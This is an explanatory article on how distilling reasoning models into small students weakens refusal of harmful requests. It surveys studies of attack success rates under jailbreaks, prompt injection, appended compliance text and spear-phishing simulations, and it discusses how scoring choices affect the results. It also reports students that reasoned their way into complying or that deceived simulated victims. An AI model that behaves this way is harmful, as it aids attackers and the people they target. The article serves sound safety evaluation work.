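# Safety regressions in small models distilled from reasoning models

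## How are small reasoning models distilled, and what does refusal depend on?

Distillation means training a small model, called the student, on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with six smaller language models distilled from it, and other developers soon published distilled models of their own. To distill a reasoning model, developers collect the teacher's traces, each made up of a chain of thought and the answer that follows it, and train the student to reproduce them. Most of the problems the teacher works through come from mathematics and programming.

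Many of the resulting student models answer harmful requests that comparable chat models refuse, even though the students trained only on harmless problems. This happens partly because of how language models come to refuse requests.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

During pretraining, developers train a language model on a large collection of web pages and books, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. A model with only this training, called a pretrained-only model, continues whatever text it is given. After a question about picking locks, it might produce instructions or an advertisement for a locksmith.

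Two further kinds of training turn a pretrained model into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations, making the example replies more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can build in safety by including refusals in the SFT conversations or by penalising harmful replies in the RL score.

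*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the RL version. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a separate reward model to tell the two apart. In the last stage of R1's training, this reward model scored R1's replies to 12,000 questions about harmlessness, including the chain of thought as well as the final answer. DeepSeek used general questions and their reward-model scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on such scores could lead to reward hacking, where replies score well without being any better.

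The RL part of DeepSeek's safety training came late and was fairly short. A pretrained-only model has had no safety training, but it may still refuse some requests. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained-only model that R1 was built on, contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. Some of those answers may well have been refusals.

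Companies that run chatbot services often add a filter outside the model. DeepSeek's official service checks each user message against a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, which judges whether the service should retract the reply. People who download a small distilled model and run it themselves get no such filter unless they build one, so safety depends mainly on which requests the model refuses.

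### Refusal, attack success and over-refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines a harmful request. Unless stated otherwise, whether a reply counts as a refusal depends on its final answer, not on its chain of thought.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that receive an answer judged unsafe. The prompt can be a plain request or a jailbreak, which disguises the request or wraps it in instructions meant to get around the model's safety training. ASR depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 test questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, R1 without the external filter gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time. When DeepSeek combined its questions with jailbreak templates, the figure rose to 85.9%. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of the same model by researchers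 at Robust Intelligence, a Cisco subsidiary, and the University of Pennsylvania, who measured an ASR of 100% on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

The ASR and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. DeepSeek's judge classed replies as unsafe, rejected, or safe, where a safe reply was a relevant answer that acknowledged the risk and added suitable cautions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 had similar unsafe rates on this test, 10.7% and 9.0%, but o1 rejected 50.4% of the questions and Claude 3.6%. DeepSeek's "rejected" class is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of refusal because it covers mechanical or irrelevant refusals, so a reply that declines and explains the danger could count as "safe". Anyone comparing refusal rates across papers has to check how each paper defines refusal.

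Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request that looks harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, one of the public benchmarks DeepSeek used, includes ten types of scenario that test for it. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so an ASR is more informative when reported with an over-refusal rate.

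### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek trained its student models on traces from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of R1, and the order of events matters for safety.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand worked solutions in a readable, conversational style. It then ran a first stage of RL on problems with checkable answers. The reward depended on correctness and on matters of form, such as keeping to one language, but did not take harmfulness into account.

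The checkpoint from this stage generated the reasoning traces. DeepSeek gave it a large set of reasoning prompts, sampled several solutions to each, and kept only the correct ones. This method is called rejection sampling, which is unrelated to refusing requests. When a fixed rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 samples.

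DeepSeek also added about 200,000 samples unrelated to reasoning, covering tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. It reused some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks, V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, but simple messages such as "hello" got none. The published description of the general samples mentions creative writing, question answering and role-play, but has no separate entry for harmful requests.

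The table below shows the breakdown of the full collection. The token shares in the last column are calculated from the sample counts and average lengths that Guo and colleagues report.

| Domain | Samples | Average length (tokens) | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
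| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek assembled this collection before training V3-Base on it and running the final RL stage, the one with the safety reward. The model that wrote the reasoning traces had therefore not yet been through that stage, although the paper's appendix on distillation loosely describes all 800,000 samples as generated with DeepSeek-R1. In LeMagIT's *DeepSeek-R1*, a French trade-press article, Florian Arthur, a data scientist at a subsidiary of the consultancy Capgemini, pointed to the earlier checkpoint to explain why the distilled models answered questions about modern Chinese history that R1 itself avoided. The checkpoint may also have differed from R1 in how it handled harmful requests. DeepSeek's safety report gives refusal rates for the finished R1 and for V3, but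 these can't be used to work out how often the checkpoint in between would have refused.

DeepSeek fine-tuned each student on the whole collection for two to three passes, with a batch size of 64 and allowing traces of up to 32,768 tokens. If the batch size counts samples, one pass took about 12,600 parameter updates. DeepSeek did not then train the students with RL, so the safety reward model used to train the final R1 never scored their replies. Guo and colleagues write that an RL stage could have improved the students substantially, but they wanted to demonstrate distillation alone and left RL to others.

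The recipe worked very well for teaching mathematics. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with more than 10,000 steps of RL. That model scored 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size. Results like these help explain why developers of small models took up distillation.

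### What the training objective measures

SFT lowers a quantity called the loss:

L = −E[log p(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is its trace, and p(y | x) is the probability that the student would produce exactly that trace after that prompt. E is the average over all training examples. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes L zero or positive, and L shrinks as the student becomes more likely to reproduce the traces.

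For example, suppose x is "How much is 5+4?" and y is "5 plus 4 is 9." The student produces y one token at a time. The probability of the whole trace is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and each token adds its own term to the loss. If the student gives "9" a probability of 0.5 after "5 plus 4 is", that token adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the token adds only 0.01. A typical mathematics trace in DeepSeek's collection has about 6,000 such terms.

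A prompt affects the loss L only if it appears in the collection. If no harmful request does, L is the same whether the student would refuse such requests or comply with them. SFT also has no direct way to mark a reply as bad, as the safety reward in RL does; it can only make the given replies more likely. Thousands of updates on algebra can still change how the student answers a harmful request, because the same parameters produce both algebra and refusals.

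Sample length also matters, but DeepSeek does not specify how it weighted long and short samples. If every token counted equally, as is common, the general samples carried only about 6% of the weight, despite making up more than a fifth of the collection. Any refusals among them would have been a small fraction of that 6%.

### Which model did each student start from?

The effect of this training on refusal also depends on the starting model, the exact checkpoint DeepSeek trained each student from. The paper and DeepSeek's model card for R1 list the same starting models for the original six students. DeepSeek released a seventh official student in May 2025 and identified that student's starting model in the card for the updated teacher, R1-0528. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, a name ending in "Instruct" indicates a chat model, while the plain name refers to the pretrained-only version.

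| Student | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretrained-only, specialised in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained-only, specialised in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained-only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Pretrained-only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Pretrained-only |
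| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat model |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B Base | Pretrained-only |

Six of the seven students started from models that had only been pretrained. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from a chat model that had already learned to refuse.

Other publications are often wrong or vague about which models the students were trained from. Zhang and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom list the Instruct versions as the "base models" of all six original students and present their results as a comparison before and after distillation. NVIDIA's page for running one of the students, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*, describes it as built on the "Llama3.1-8B-Instruct architecture". This may be loose wording, because the chat version and the pretrained-only version share an architecture. DeepSeek trained the students,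 so its own documents are the better authority.

The confusion matters because "less safe than its base" can mean two different things. It can mean that the student refuses less often than its starting model did. It can also mean that the student refuses less often than the chat model of the same family and size, from which it may never have descended. If each name below stands for that model's refusal rate on the same test, the two comparisons are related as follows:

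student − chat model = (student − starting model) + (starting model − chat model)

The first bracket is the change that distillation caused. The second is a gap that existed before distillation, because the starting model had not received the chat model's safety training. For the 70B student, the second bracket is zero, so the two comparisons give the same result. Each of the other students could refuse more often than its starting model but still less often than the chat model. Comparing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is useful to someone choosing which to download, but on its own it cannot show that distillation reduced refusal.

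### Open versions of the recipe

To separate the two brackets, researchers can distil their own students from starting models of their choice. They need open data to do this, because DeepSeek released its students' weights but not the full training collection. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes an effort to match the reasoning of DeepSeek's 7B student by fine-tuning a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, coding and science. The description mentions no equivalent of DeepSeek's general samples, so a copy that matches the original in mathematics may still treat harmful requests differently. Safety researchers have also used other open collections of reasoning traces, including s1.1, OpenThoughts and AM-DeepSeek.

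*DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* lists the fine-tuning data and methods for the seventh official distilled model as undisclosed, which makes that model harder to reproduce.

### Three explanations for the missing refusals

There are three possible explanations when a student refuses less than comparable chat models. The training traces may have contained no refusals for the student to learn from. The teacher may refuse harmful requests, but its refusals may not transfer to a student trained on its outputs. Or the starting model may have already refused such requests, and training on reasoning traces overwrote that behaviour.

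## How much less safe are distilled models than comparable chat models?

On plain harmful requests, distilled models have refused between 6 and 58 percentage points less often than the chat models they started from. Results on disguised requests are mixed, and in a few tests the distilled model gave hardly any harmful answers. All the distilled models discussed here came out in 2025.

The clearest evidence comes from students that started from chat models, such as DeepSeek's 70B student, because distillation then accounts for the whole difference.

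### DeepSeek's 70B student on direct requests

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared this student with its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on four sets of harmful requests. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 prompts covering risks named in government regulations and company policies. The other three sets come from CyberSecEval, a collection of cybersecurity tests:

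- The 377 MITRE prompts ask for help with cyberattacks.
- The 500 code-interpreter prompts try to get a model that can run code to do something unsafe with it.
- In the 200 spear-phishing conversations, the model receives instructions to deceive a simulated victim over several messages.

GPT-4o judged the replies. On the first three sets, a reply counted as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. A phishing conversation counted as safe only if the model never tried to deceive the victim.

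| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, safe | 70B student, safe | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9% | 46.0% | −6.9 |
| MITRE | 27.1% | 22.3% | −4.8 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | −27.2 |
| Spear phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | −4.0 |

The student was less safe on all four tests, but the evidence is stronger on some than on others. AIR-Bench has more than 5,000 prompts, and the drop there is much too large to be chance. The drop on MITRE was about 18 replies out of 377, which could plausibly be chance. On spear phishing, the difference was eight conversations out of 200, but Llama had already gone along with the deception in 96% of them, so the student could not have done much worse than Llama.

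The code-interpreter test shows by far the largest drop. R1 itself had a similar gap on this test, with 49.6% of its replies judged safe compared with 82.2% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.4%, so a reasoning model can still do well on it.

The AIR-Bench average also hides large differences between topics. Llama was more than 20 points safer than the student in some categories, including operational misuse and security risks, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

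Zhou and colleagues also checked for over-refusal, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The student fully refused 4.4% of them and Llama 2.4%, a difference of five prompts. If distillation had simply made the model more willing to answer everything, the student should have refused fewer than Llama. This is a weak test because Llama refused so few, but the results don't suggest that the less safe student was also less over-cautious.

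### Unsafe answers can also become more useful

A safety rate counts every unsafe answer equally, whether it offers a vague hint or a complete plan. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how helpful the unsafe answers were. They took the AIR-Bench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models trained to rate helpfulness. The student's answers scored higher overall, and Zhou and colleagues describe the reasoning models' answers as more detailed and better structured.

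In the spear-phishing test, an automated grader scored each model's skill at deception from 0 to 5. The average rose from 1.61 for Llama to 1.96 for the student. Most of the increase came from building rapport with the victim, which rose from 1.09 to 1.68. Persuasion rose from 2.12 to 2.31 and argumentation from 1.63 to 1.91.

The student attempted deception slightly more often than Llama, but this explains little of the difference in their scores. Even if every conversation in which Llama made no attempt scored zero, its average over the other 96% would be only about 1.68. A bigger concern is that the grader, Llama 3.3, was also one of the two models being tested. The scores are best treated as rough evidence that the student had become better at a task both models were willing to do.

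### Students distilled from open data

Some students from other developers lost far more safety. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested four students alongside the chat models they started from: OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker-32B, both trained on the OpenThoughts traces; s1.1-32B, trained on the s1.1 collection; and DeepSeek's 70B student.

The researchers tested the models with plain harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and disguised ones from WildJailbreak. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. Each pair of figures in the table gives the starting model's refusal rate, then the student's.

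| Student | Starting model | Refusals, StrongREJECT | Refusals, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.21% → 37.29% | 10.70% → 12.45% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00% → 46.04% | 13.30% → 5.80% |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00% → 49.38% | 13.30% → 4.90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.63% → 89.17% | 19.50% → 28.25% |

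All the starting models refused about 95% of the plain requests. The three students distilled from open data refused fewer than half. The refusal rate of DeepSeek's student fell by 6.5 points, close to the 6.9-point drop that Zhou and colleagues measured on AIR-Bench. DeepSeek's student differs from the other three in size, model family and training data, so this comparison can't show why its refusal rate fell less.

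The students also became worse at other things that chat models learn. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about format, OpenThinker-7B fell from 67.84% to 34.20% and s1.1-32B from 77.26% to 37.34%. DeepSeek's student fell from 89.83% to 76.89%, the smallest loss of the four. Training on traces may have disturbed a wide range of chat behaviour, including refusal.

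How much refusal the students had lost also depended on whether they reasoned before answering. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought directly after the prompt, so that the student had to answer at once. In another, they replaced the student's chain of thought with a summary written by GPT-4o. The refusal rates on StrongREJECT were as follows:

| Student | Full chain of thought | Summary only | No chain of thought |
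|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.29% | 50.83% | 79.79% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.04% | 65.00% | 88.54% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.38% | 53.96% | 64.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.17% | 93.54% | 99.17% |

OpenThinker-7B refused more than twice as often when it couldn't reason first. The three smaller students still refused less often than their starting models, so skipping the chain of thought recovered only part of the loss. It also lowered the DeepSeek student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, from 71.57% to 41.17%.

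Zhao and colleagues also found that OpenThinker-7B's chains of thought averaged 2,410 tokens on the StrongREJECT requests where it did worse than its starting model, compared with 1,422 where it did better. They take this as a sign that overly long reasoning can harm performance. But deciding to refuse may take fewer words than planning a full answer, so the short chains may be a result of refusing. The experiment without a chain of thought is stronger evidence, because it changed the reasoning and kept the requests the same.

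### Disguised requests and other attacks

Jailbreak results are mixed. On WildJailbreak, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B refused less often than their starting model. OpenThinker-7B refused slightly more often than its own starting model, and DeepSeek's 70B distilled model improved by almost 9 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the 70B student was better at resisting jailbreaks. On 810 jailbreak prompts from the WildGuard collection, its ASR was 74.56%, compared with 82.11% for Llama. This contradicts their conclusion, which describes the student as less safe in all the safety tests. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent, because the teams that built WildGuard and WildJailbreak overlap and both studies used GPT-4o as the judge.

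The improvement may be because reasoning gives a model more chance to recognize a disguised harmful request. Zhou and colleagues observed cases where a reasoning model identified a hazard in its chain of thought and then gave a fairly safe answer. The starting models also refused so few of these prompts that they had little room to get worse. Even after improving, DeepSeek's student failed on more than 70% of the prompts in both collections.

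A distilled model can give a safe final answer after unsafe reasoning. Zhao and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer separately on WildJailbreak. Of the replies from DeepSeek's distilled model, 11.20% were safe throughout, and another 17.05% had an unsafe chain of thought followed by a safe answer. OpenThinker-7B gave safe answers 12.45% of the time, always after an unsafe chain of thought.

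The 70B student was clearly worse than Llama at resisting prompt injection, an attack that adds instructions to override those the model is supposed to follow. Across 251 prompts, Zhou and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.04% for the student and 25.09% for Llama. The whole difference came from direct injections, where the user types the conflicting instruction. The ASR for these was 33.67% for the student and 15.80% for Llama. Both models had an ASR of 58.18% on indirect injections, where the instruction sits inside other text the model has to process.

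The largest gap for this student comes from a Huawei study of 32 open models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested the student on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, each followed by text encouraging the model to comply. The student's ASR was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the same kind of added text. Neither figure measures how the models respond to requests without the added text.

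Some of this gap may come from the design of the comparison. DeepSeek trained the student from Llama 3.3, not Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues also count a reply as unsafe if either its chain of thought or its final answer is unsafe, so a chat model that writes no chain of thought has one fewer way to fail. They acknowledge that their safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, sometimes flags a chain of thought for discussing harm even when the model then refuses.

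These problems probably don't account for most of a 51-point gap. Li and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, with similar text added at the end. Counting the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the ASR by 0.4 to 8.4 points. The added text also has a modest effect on most models, raising the average ASR across the study by 2.8 points when models reasoned first and 5.0 points when they didn't. The 70B student may be unusually sensitive to this kind of attack, or the AdvBench requests may expose a weakness that StrongREJECT doesn't.

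A broader comparison suggests that reasoning models are not weaker against every attack. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, paired three reasoning models with related chat models:

- DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3
- Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct
- NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

Across 35 attack tests, the attack success rate averaged 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the chat models. The study included none of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the result provides little evidence about distillation itself.

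The small difference in averages also hides large differences between attacks. The reasoning models' ASR was 62.97% on an automated jailbreak called Tree of Attacks, about twice the chat models' 30.83%. But the reasoning models complied with only 4.40% of requests for malicious web scripts, compared with 33.11% for the chat models. Tree of Attacks was one of the 35 tests, while 17 were versions of the same role-play jailbreak. A different mix of attacks could easily have reversed the overall result.

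### Students that started from pretrained-only models

DeepSeek's smaller students started from pretrained-only models, so distillation alone can't explain the gap between them and chat models. Zhang and colleagues compared all six of DeepSeek's original students with chat models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark. Its first part has multiple-choice questions about identifying risky content, and its second part has risky questions that the model should decline. The researchers report a rejection rate, a responsibility rate for replies that offer responsible guidance, and a harm rate for harmful replies. Each cell below gives the chat model's figure first, then the student's.

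| Student | Risk identification | Rejection rate | Responsibility rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50% → 54.44% | 58.96% → 58.96% | 49.24% → 47.08% | 15.77% → 7.13% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01% → 66.50% | 64.15% → 60.48% | 62.20% → 49.03% | 7.13% → 3.02% |
| Llama 8B | 69.18% → 76.45% | 60.69% → 59.40% | 44.71% → 50.76% | 3.67% → 3.02% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.64% → 81.88% | 63.93% → 59.40% | 63.71% → 50.54% | 0.00% → 1.30% |
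| Qwen 32B | 87.68% → 82.13% | 63.71% → 62.85% | 63.28% → 52.70% | 0.00% → 0.86% |
| Llama 70B | 87.43% → 82.58% | 52.48% → 55.08% | 50.32% → 53.78% | 6.91% → 3.46% |
| Average | 76.17% → 74.00% | 60.65% → 59.36% | 55.58% → 50.65% | 5.58% → 3.13% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. Three of the four averages support this, but the harm rate improved, falling from 5.58% to 3.13%. The paper's summary lists this drop together with the drops in rejection and responsibility, then acknowledges that distillation partly reduced harmful replies.

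More than half of the improvement in the harm rate comes from the smallest pair, because the chat model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gave harmful replies unusually often. But the 14B and 32B students gave a few harmful replies, while their chat counterparts gave none.

On average, the distilled models declined almost as often as the chat models, offered responsible guidance less often and gave fewer harmful replies. These results are compatible because a model can answer a risky question without causing harm. About 40% of the distilled models' replies were not rejections, but only about 3% of all their replies were harmful.

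The 70B row is the only true comparison before and after distillation. The student did better than Llama on all three measures in the second part, but worse on the multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese during pretraining and that the Chinese material in DeepSeek's training data made up for it. They did not test this, but it could explain why the student refuses plain requests less often than Llama in English and more often in Chinese.

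Discrimination questions were an exception to this improvement. All six students declined fewer of them than their chat counterparts did. The 70B student declined 19.80%, compared with 25.89% for its chat counterpart. The chat models were already weak here, declining no more than a third of the questions.

### Two results in the students' favour

DeepSeek's seventh distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was safer than the comparable chat model Qwen3-8B in one of Li and colleagues' tests. On 9,236 SorryBench prompts with encouraging text added at the end, its attack success rate was 9.04%, compared with 16.07% for Qwen3-8B. Both models wrote a chain of thought, so the rule for counting unsafe replies applied equally to both. The distilled model also did better when only final answers counted, at 7.48% against 12.55%.

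The student's advantage over Qwen3-8B disappeared when Li and colleagues placed the attack text at the start of the model's own reply. The student's attack success rate (ASR) was then 37.25%, compared with 36.49% for Qwen3-8B. In final answers alone, the student did worse, with an ASR of 22.47% against 17.81%.

Li and colleagues treat Qwen3-8B as the student's starting model, but DeepSeek started from the version that had only been pretrained. The student was therefore not descended from the chat model it matched or beat on safety under two attacks, at least when the whole reply was scored. Some of the student's caution may have come from its fine-tuning data, which is undisclosed.

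Li and colleagues did compare three other students with the pretrained-only models that DeepSeek had started from. When they added text to the end of the request, the 32B student resisted better than its starting model, while the 7B and 14B students showed little improvement. Li and colleagues still conclude that distillation leads to "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". That description fits the 70B student much better than these three, whose starting models had no safety training to degrade.

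The lowest ASR for any of DeepSeek's students is 2%, which Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) measured for the 8B Llama model in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*. They gave the unmodified student 100 harmful requests on subjects including cybercrime, harassment, disinformation, and chemical and biological hazards. They read all the outputs themselves after finding that an automated judge missed many harmful replies. The student's two harmful replies both described how to prepare a chemical and included safety warnings.

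Mistral-7B, a chat model, had an ASR of 8% on the same requests. This doesn't show that distillation made the student safer, because Mistral-7B comes from a different model family and, with 100 requests, the difference between two and eight harmful replies could be chance. Xu and colleagues also removed replies in which the student had failed to understand the question, which makes their ASR harder to compare with those in other studies.

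Still, the 2% figure is close to the 3.02% harm rate Zhang and colleagues found for the same student in Chinese. Xu and colleagues saw that the student identified many requests as harmful early in its chain of thought and then reasoned about how to decline. Because its starting model had only been pretrained, the student must have learned this behaviour from Llama's pretraining data or DeepSeek's training data.

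## How far does the result depend on the student, the training data and the scoring?

Two research teams tested the same distilled model and got very different results. Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on plain harmful requests. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine reasoning models, including this one, on the 313 plain requests in StrongREJECT and reported ASRs between 60% and 95%. Both teams used the model DeepSeek released, so the difference probably comes from the requests, the test settings and the rule for deciding when an answer is harmful. The choice of comparison model also matters, because it determines whether a gap can be attributed to distillation.

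### Choosing the comparison model

DeepSeek's smaller students and the chat models in the same family are best thought of as separate successors of one pretrained-only model, which is how Tsatsos (2026) treats them in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. A safety gap between a student and a chat model can simply reflect the chat model's safety training.

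Comparing a student with a chat model can make distillation appear to reduce refusals when it increased them. Suppose a pretrained-only model refuses 20% of harmful requests before distillation and 40% after. If the chat model from the same family refuses 90%, the student is 50 points behind, even though distillation doubled its refusal rate.

Researchers could test the pretrained-only model directly, but the results are hard to interpret because the model may continue the request instead of answering it. A judge may then score the irrelevant text as harmless even though the model did not refuse.

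Comparing siblings can still show how two training recipes differ. Li and colleagues ranked 32 open models by their resistance to attack, and the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was among the three safest, ahead of its chat sibling. In Mistral's Ministral 3 family, however, the 14B chat model was consistently safer than the reasoning model. Much seems to depend on what the developer does after pretraining.

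The chat model may also be distilled. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger Qwen3 model and skipped the RL stages that the larger model went through. Comparing Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B therefore compares two distilled models with different teachers.

The table below sorts the main comparisons by whether they measure the effect of distillation. It includes experiments from *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, in which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained their own students from chat models.

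| Study | Students | Compared with | Measures the effect of distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek 70B | Its starting model | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | OpenThinker 7B and 32B, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek 70B | Their starting models | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Students trained from Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 chat models | Their starting models | Yes |
| Yong and Bach | s1.1 7B, 14B and 32B | Their starting models | Yes |
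| Yong and Bach | DeepSeek 7B and 8B | Models listed as "Qwen" and "Llama-3.1" | Probably not |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek's six original students | Chat models | Only for the 70B student |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek 70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Nearly; DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, 14B and 32B | Their pretrained-only starting models | Yes, but there was little refusal to lose |
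| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | No |

The "probably not" is an inference. Yong and Bach describe their comparison models as safety-aligned and report that all had ASRs below 5%, which suggests that they compared DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students with chat models rather than with the models DeepSeek started from.

Most like-for-like comparisons on plain English requests still show some loss of safety. The overall finding therefore doesn't depend on choosing the wrong comparison model, although that choice may affect the size of a particular gap.

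### Scoring the thought, the answer or both

A judge can score a reasoning model's thinking and its final answer separately. Li and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B on SorryBench, without adding any text to encourage compliance. They also tested the model with its thinking switched off.

| What counts as unsafe | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| An unsafe chain of thought | 9.45% |
| An unsafe final answer | 11.48% |
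| Either of the two | 15.63% |
| An unsafe reply with thinking switched off | 8.79% |

The judge found an unsafe chain of thought in 9.45% of replies, an unsafe answer in 11.48%, and at least one of the two in 15.63%. The first two figures add up to 5.30 points more than the third, so both parts were unsafe in 5.30% of replies. Only the chain of thought was unsafe in 4.15%, and only the answer in 6.18%. More than half of the unsafe answers therefore followed a chain of thought that the judge considered safe.

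The scoring rule matters most when only one of the two models being compared writes out its reasoning before answering. Qwen3-8B was 2.69 points less safe with reasoning than without it when only final answers were scored, and 6.84 points less safe when unsafe reasoning also counted. The four models in this test were on average 1.49 points less safe with reasoning when only final answers were scored, and 7.01 points less safe when unsafe reasoning also counted.

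It is reasonable to score either the final answer alone or the chain of thought as well. A chatbot user may see only the answer, but someone running an open model can read the whole chain of thought, including any harmful instructions in it. Researchers who score both should also report the answer-only figure, so that readers can compare it with results for chat models.

Li and colleagues had their safety classifier judge each reply nine times and used the majority verdict. This reduces random variation, but it can't correct a consistent error, such as a tendency to flag thoughts that discuss harm without assisting with it.

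### Where to draw the line

Many judges score harmfulness on a scale, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to score final answers from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 2 or more as a successful attack. An answer scores 2 if it is mostly unhelpful but contains one non-trivial detail, or if it gives only vague guidance.

Zhu and colleagues also used a five-point scale, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but counted only scores of 3 or more. They describe a 3 as "moderately harmful", with some potentially dangerous information. The two scales aren't identical, but an answer that scored 2 would count as a successful attack in one study and a refusal in the other.

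A low cut-off may penalize reasoning models more than chat models. A student that discusses a request for several paragraphs before declining has more chances to reveal a useful detail than a chat model that declines in one sentence. But the cut-off doesn't account for all the harmful scores. Yong and Bach also examined 102 replies in which s1.1-7B had reasoned its way into helping. About 90% of the answers scored 3, so they would have counted as harmful under either cut-off. These replies were selected, so the 90% doesn't apply to the model's harmful answers in general.

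### Thinking limits and system prompts

Yong and Bach fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens in their safety tests. Distilled models often write much more, as OpenThinker-7B did in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

The effect of a 500-token thinking limit on the results is hard to predict. Less thinking might make a model safer, as it did when Zhao and colleagues removed the chain of thought. But the limit might also cut off a model's reasoning before it turns toward refusing. Yong and Bach allowed up to 8,000 thinking tokens when they later tested s1.1-7B and their safety-trained version of it on mathematics and science, so the models' safety and reasoning scores were measured under different conditions.

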